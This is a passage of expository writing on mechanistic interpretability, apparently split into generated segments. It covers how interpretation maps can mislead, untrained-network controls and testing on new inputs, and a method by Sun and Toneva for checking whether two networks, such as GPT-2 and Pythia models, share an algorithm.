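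Even a very small map can add a missing step. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a circuit with four input bits that computes two values:

D₁ = 1 if the first pair of bits is equal;

D₂ = 1 if both pairs are equal or both are unequal.

The circuit computes D₂ directly from all four bits and outputs it, without separately computing whether the second pair is equal. But D₁ equals D₂ exactly when the second pair is equal, so a map that simply compares D₁ with D₂ makes the circuit look as if it tests each pair first. A limit on the map's complexity strict enough to exclude this comparison might also exclude the true encoding in another network.

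Running the same search on an untrained network is a useful control. If a map scores as well there as on the trained network, the score is little evidence of what training produced. The control shows when a map is too powerful for the task, though it doesn't supply the missing measure of complexity. It is less useful against parasite features, because an untrained network may lack the directions that the map connects.

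### Does the match hold on new inputs?

A map that stores precomputed answers has no answer for an input it hasn't stored. When Sutter and colleagues trained their non-linear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, the agreement score was low. This suggests that the map had learned facts about particular names rather than a general way to read the model's state.

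Geiger, Harding and Icard also emphasise new inputs, but they draw a different conclusion from the theorem. They accept that a network implements an algorithm even if the map is very complicated, because we can still use the map to control the network. But they think such an implementation often explains nothing, because a good explanation should predict what the network will do in situations we haven't tested. They cite experiments in which internal variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would handle variants of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

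It seems better to reserve "runs this algorithm" for the stronger claim, because otherwise the phrase means little more than "computes this function" for networks that meet the theorem's assumptions. The weaker sense is still useful to an engineer who only wants to control the network on a fixed set of inputs.

But the new inputs must differ systematically from the old ones, because the scores above 80% on untrained networks already came from inputs the map had not been trained on. A map can pass even a harder test because it has learned the algorithm as a general rule and is still doing the computing itself. A match may also fail on new inputs because the network uses a narrower method, such as memorising its training examples. To tell these cases apart, we also need to know whether the network answers the new inputs correctly and whether the map succeeds on untrained networks too.

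### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tests whether two networks share an algorithm without having to propose what the algorithm is. The method makes variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task. It then tests repeatedly whether a network's internal vectors are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network, after the best linear transformation. The score is 0 if its own variant is always closer, and 1 if it is closer only half the time, because then the comparison doesn't distinguish the two networks.

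They first tried this on transformers whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks from each. Four of the programs sort the list, and the other two look for duplicates by counting. Networks from the same program had high scores. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting programs but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, although all 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

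On the task of completing sentences with the right name, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models of all sizes. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the explanation to one with 2.8 billion.

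The method still relies on some of the assumptions it was meant to avoid. It needs a circuit to determine which parts of a network don't matter, and a network can have several circuits. It also compares internal vectors by linear transformations, so it could miss a shared algorithm if the two networks encode its variables in different non-linear ways. A high score doesn't identify the shared algorithm, so someone still has to work out the algorithm for at least one of the networks.
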